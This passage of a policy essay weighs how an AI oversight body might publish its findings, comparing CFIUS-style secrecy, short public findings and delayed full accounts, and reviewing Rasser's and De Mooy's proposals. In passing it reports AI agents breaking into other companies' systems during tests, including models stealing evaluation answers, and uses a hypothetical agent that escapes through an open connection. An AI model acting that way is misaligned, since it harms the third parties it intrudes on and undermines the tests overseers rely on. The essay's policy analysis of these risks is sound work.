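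The overseer therefore has to choose between naming a model and publishing very little about it. Naming would do less harm than in a CFIUS case, because the public already knows about a released model and developers publish some of its failures themselves. A finding that a product misbehaved can hurt sales, but customers have a legitimate interest in it. Unreleased models are the exception. OpenAI and Anthropic each described a research prototype involved in their incidents without naming it. An overseer could withhold such a model's name until the developer released it.

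### How fast would precedents age?

A published CFIUS decision on a sensor maker might guide buyers for years, but a frontier model's test score may be of little use after its successor appears. A particular jailbreak is no longer a useful lesson once developers block it. If an overseer's published precedents consisted of scores and prompts, they would soon be out of date.

The break-ins suggest that some lessons last longer. Anthropic's earliest case dates from January 2026, the next from April, and Google's from May. All of them happened in tests built or run by Irregular. If Anthropic had found and published the January case at once, the later ones might not have happened. That is a guess about what companies would have done, but the lesson still applied several months and several new models later. Reasons for choosing a remedy should last longer still, such as why officials accepted monitoring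 for one agent and insisted on a limited release for another.

An overseer could publish such lessons as soon as the developer had fixed the problem, while they were still useful, with a final deadline of perhaps six months so that a slow developer could not delay publication indefinitely.

### Would published thresholds invite gaming?

Developers might design models to stay just outside a published threshold. De Mooy shows how this could work with computing power, which several laws and bills use as a threshold. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model, and a pending federal bill uses 10²⁶. A company could stop training just short of the threshold and then improve the model by fine-tuning, which takes comparatively little computing. More efficient training methods also let developers build a stronger model below the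 same threshold.

De Mooy proposes using a public number only for initial screening, testing for dangerous abilities as well, and updating the criteria. She points out that the government has long published the encryption strength or processor performance at which export rules apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

Thresholds based on a model's abilities are less open to harmful gaming. If a developer made its model worse at cyberattacks to avoid review, the overseer would have achieved much of its purpose. Gaming would be harmful if the developer made the model look weaker in tests than it was. A developer that knew the threshold could aim just below it, but one that didn't could still hide as much ability as possible, so keeping the threshold secret offers little protection. Surprise tests by outsiders would offer more.

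An overseer could publish which abilities it measures and what level triggers action, but keep the test questions and answers secret. They need protection even from the model taking the test, because OpenAI's models broke into another company to get the answers to an evaluation.

### Three designs compared

Larkspur's case can show how three possible arrangements would work. Suppose its agent escaped because a contractor had left an internet connection open, and the agent then entered another company's system.

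Under full CFIUS secrecy, Larkspur and the overseer would agree on better monitoring and a limited release, but the public would see only the limited release. Quillon, which might use the same contractor, would learn nothing useful unless Larkspur chose to speak. Larkspur's customers would have to rely on Larkspur's own account.

In the second design, the overseer would keep Larkspur's files confidential but publish a short finding when it decided:

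> During testing, Larkspur's coding agent reached the internet through a connection a contractor had left open and entered another company's system. Larkspur may offer the agent to selected customers now, and to everyone once tests show that its new monitoring stops this behavior. We have told other developers which setting to check.

The finding omits the victim, the technical route and everything about how Larkspur built the agent. It would still let Quillon check its contractor and let a bank ask Larkspur hard questions. But officials could write much less. On December 2, 2026, three US agencies published a statement on the ability of new AI models to weaken cryptography, the mathematics that protects digital communications. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies had assessed recent discoveries with the companies and found no "immediate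 and widespread threat". The agencies did not identify the affected systems. They had good reason to keep that information from attackers, but a bank couldn't tell from the statement which of its systems to replace first.

The third design would delay publication until the developer had fixed the problem, then release a fuller account with the evidence and the alternatives officials had considered. Researchers could learn more from this account than from a short finding, and it would be less likely to help attackers. Until then, however, customers would use Larkspur's agent without knowing what it had done. Officials might also postpone publication indefinitely, as they did with the surveillance court's opinions before Congress intervened.

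| Design | What the public learns at the decision | What it learns later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CFIUS secrecy | Whatever the developer announces | Yearly statistics | Other developers and users cannot learn from a failure |
| Confidential files, short public finding | The problem, the decision and the main reason | Nothing more | Officials may publish too little to be useful |
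| Publication after a delay | Nothing from the overseer | The evidence and fuller reasoning | Users are uninformed when they most need to know |

The second and third designs are compatible. An overseer could publish a short finding when it makes its decision and a longer account after the repair. Doing both would remove the main weakness of the delayed design and make evasive short findings easier to expose. Anonymity is nearly impossible with so few models, but the small number also makes written reasons practical. Two publications per case would take more staff time, but the overseer would handle only 24 cases a year, while CFIUS clears hundreds.

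### Rasser's call for written findings

Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, proposes a law that would require such findings. He would build an independent agency around CAISI that would review frontier models for 30 days before release and publish unclassified findings alongside any classified assessment. In an emergency, the agency could examine a claimed danger within 72 hours and impose temporary limits, but it would have to get the claim independently validated and issue a written determination within 30 days. An order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline, and courts could review the result.

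His remedies would range from a patch with extra monitoring to an emergency order. Under his plan, restrictions in the June case could have continued past the deadline only if Commerce had explained in writing why a patch was not enough.

Skeptics doubt that anyone could do this in 72 hours. Rasser replies that officials would check one claim against results from the earlier review rather than evaluate the whole model again. That is plausible for a jailbreak such as Amazon's, but the check would be harder for an ability that the first tests had not covered.

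Another objection is that the agency would come to serve the developers it reviews. Rasser answers that in June a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a shutdown with no public record, which he considers worse. That episode shows that the present arrangement is open to influence, but not that his agency would be safe from it. His proposed safeguards are more persuasive, particularly funding from Congress instead of industry fees, and competing outside evaluators. Published findings would help because outsiders could compare how the agency treated rival companies.

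Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, opposes giving the government any power to hold up model releases. He argues that an administration could demand concessions unrelated to safety, because a company cannot earn money from a model until officials approve it. He cites China, where security assessments for public AI services grew into a licensing system that also enforces political content rules. China's courts and politics differ greatly from America's, so the example is weaker evidence than he suggests. But CFIUS began by monitoring investments, and by 2025 it had reviewed a deal that ended with a government veto over U.S. Steel's name.

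Written findings would not prevent such demands, but they would make it easier to notice conditions unrelated to the stated risk. Congress could also require findings without giving the overseer power to block releases. Loesel prefers CAISI's voluntary testing, and CAISI could publish its conclusions under that system, as it used to. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI, days after the June executive order, to stop issuing public reports.

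Critics also worry that a 30-day review could slow American companies competing with cheaper Chinese models. Rasser expects most of the review to overlap with the developers' own testing. He also argues that companies can plan for a scheduled review, whereas the June shutdown cut off customers without notice for 18 days. De Mooy would add a rule that a model may go on sale when the time runs out unless officials invoke another legal power and state their reasons. Her rule would protect developers from open-ended reviews, but a dangerous model might go on sale because an understaffed overseer had not finished reviewing it. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at about 30 and cites estimates that a properly equipped center would need $84 million to $100 million a year.

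His proposal is least specific about what a finding must contain. Officials could satisfy a bare duty to publish by writing that they had found "credible evidence" of a risk, the phrase President Obama used when he prohibited the Ralls purchase. They could also move the important facts into the classified version. De Mooy's proposal fills part of this gap. It would give the developer a right of appeal to another authority and a written explanation of the evidence, reasoning and standard, with only narrow deletions for national security. Officials who failed to report as required would have to notify an inspector general or Congress.
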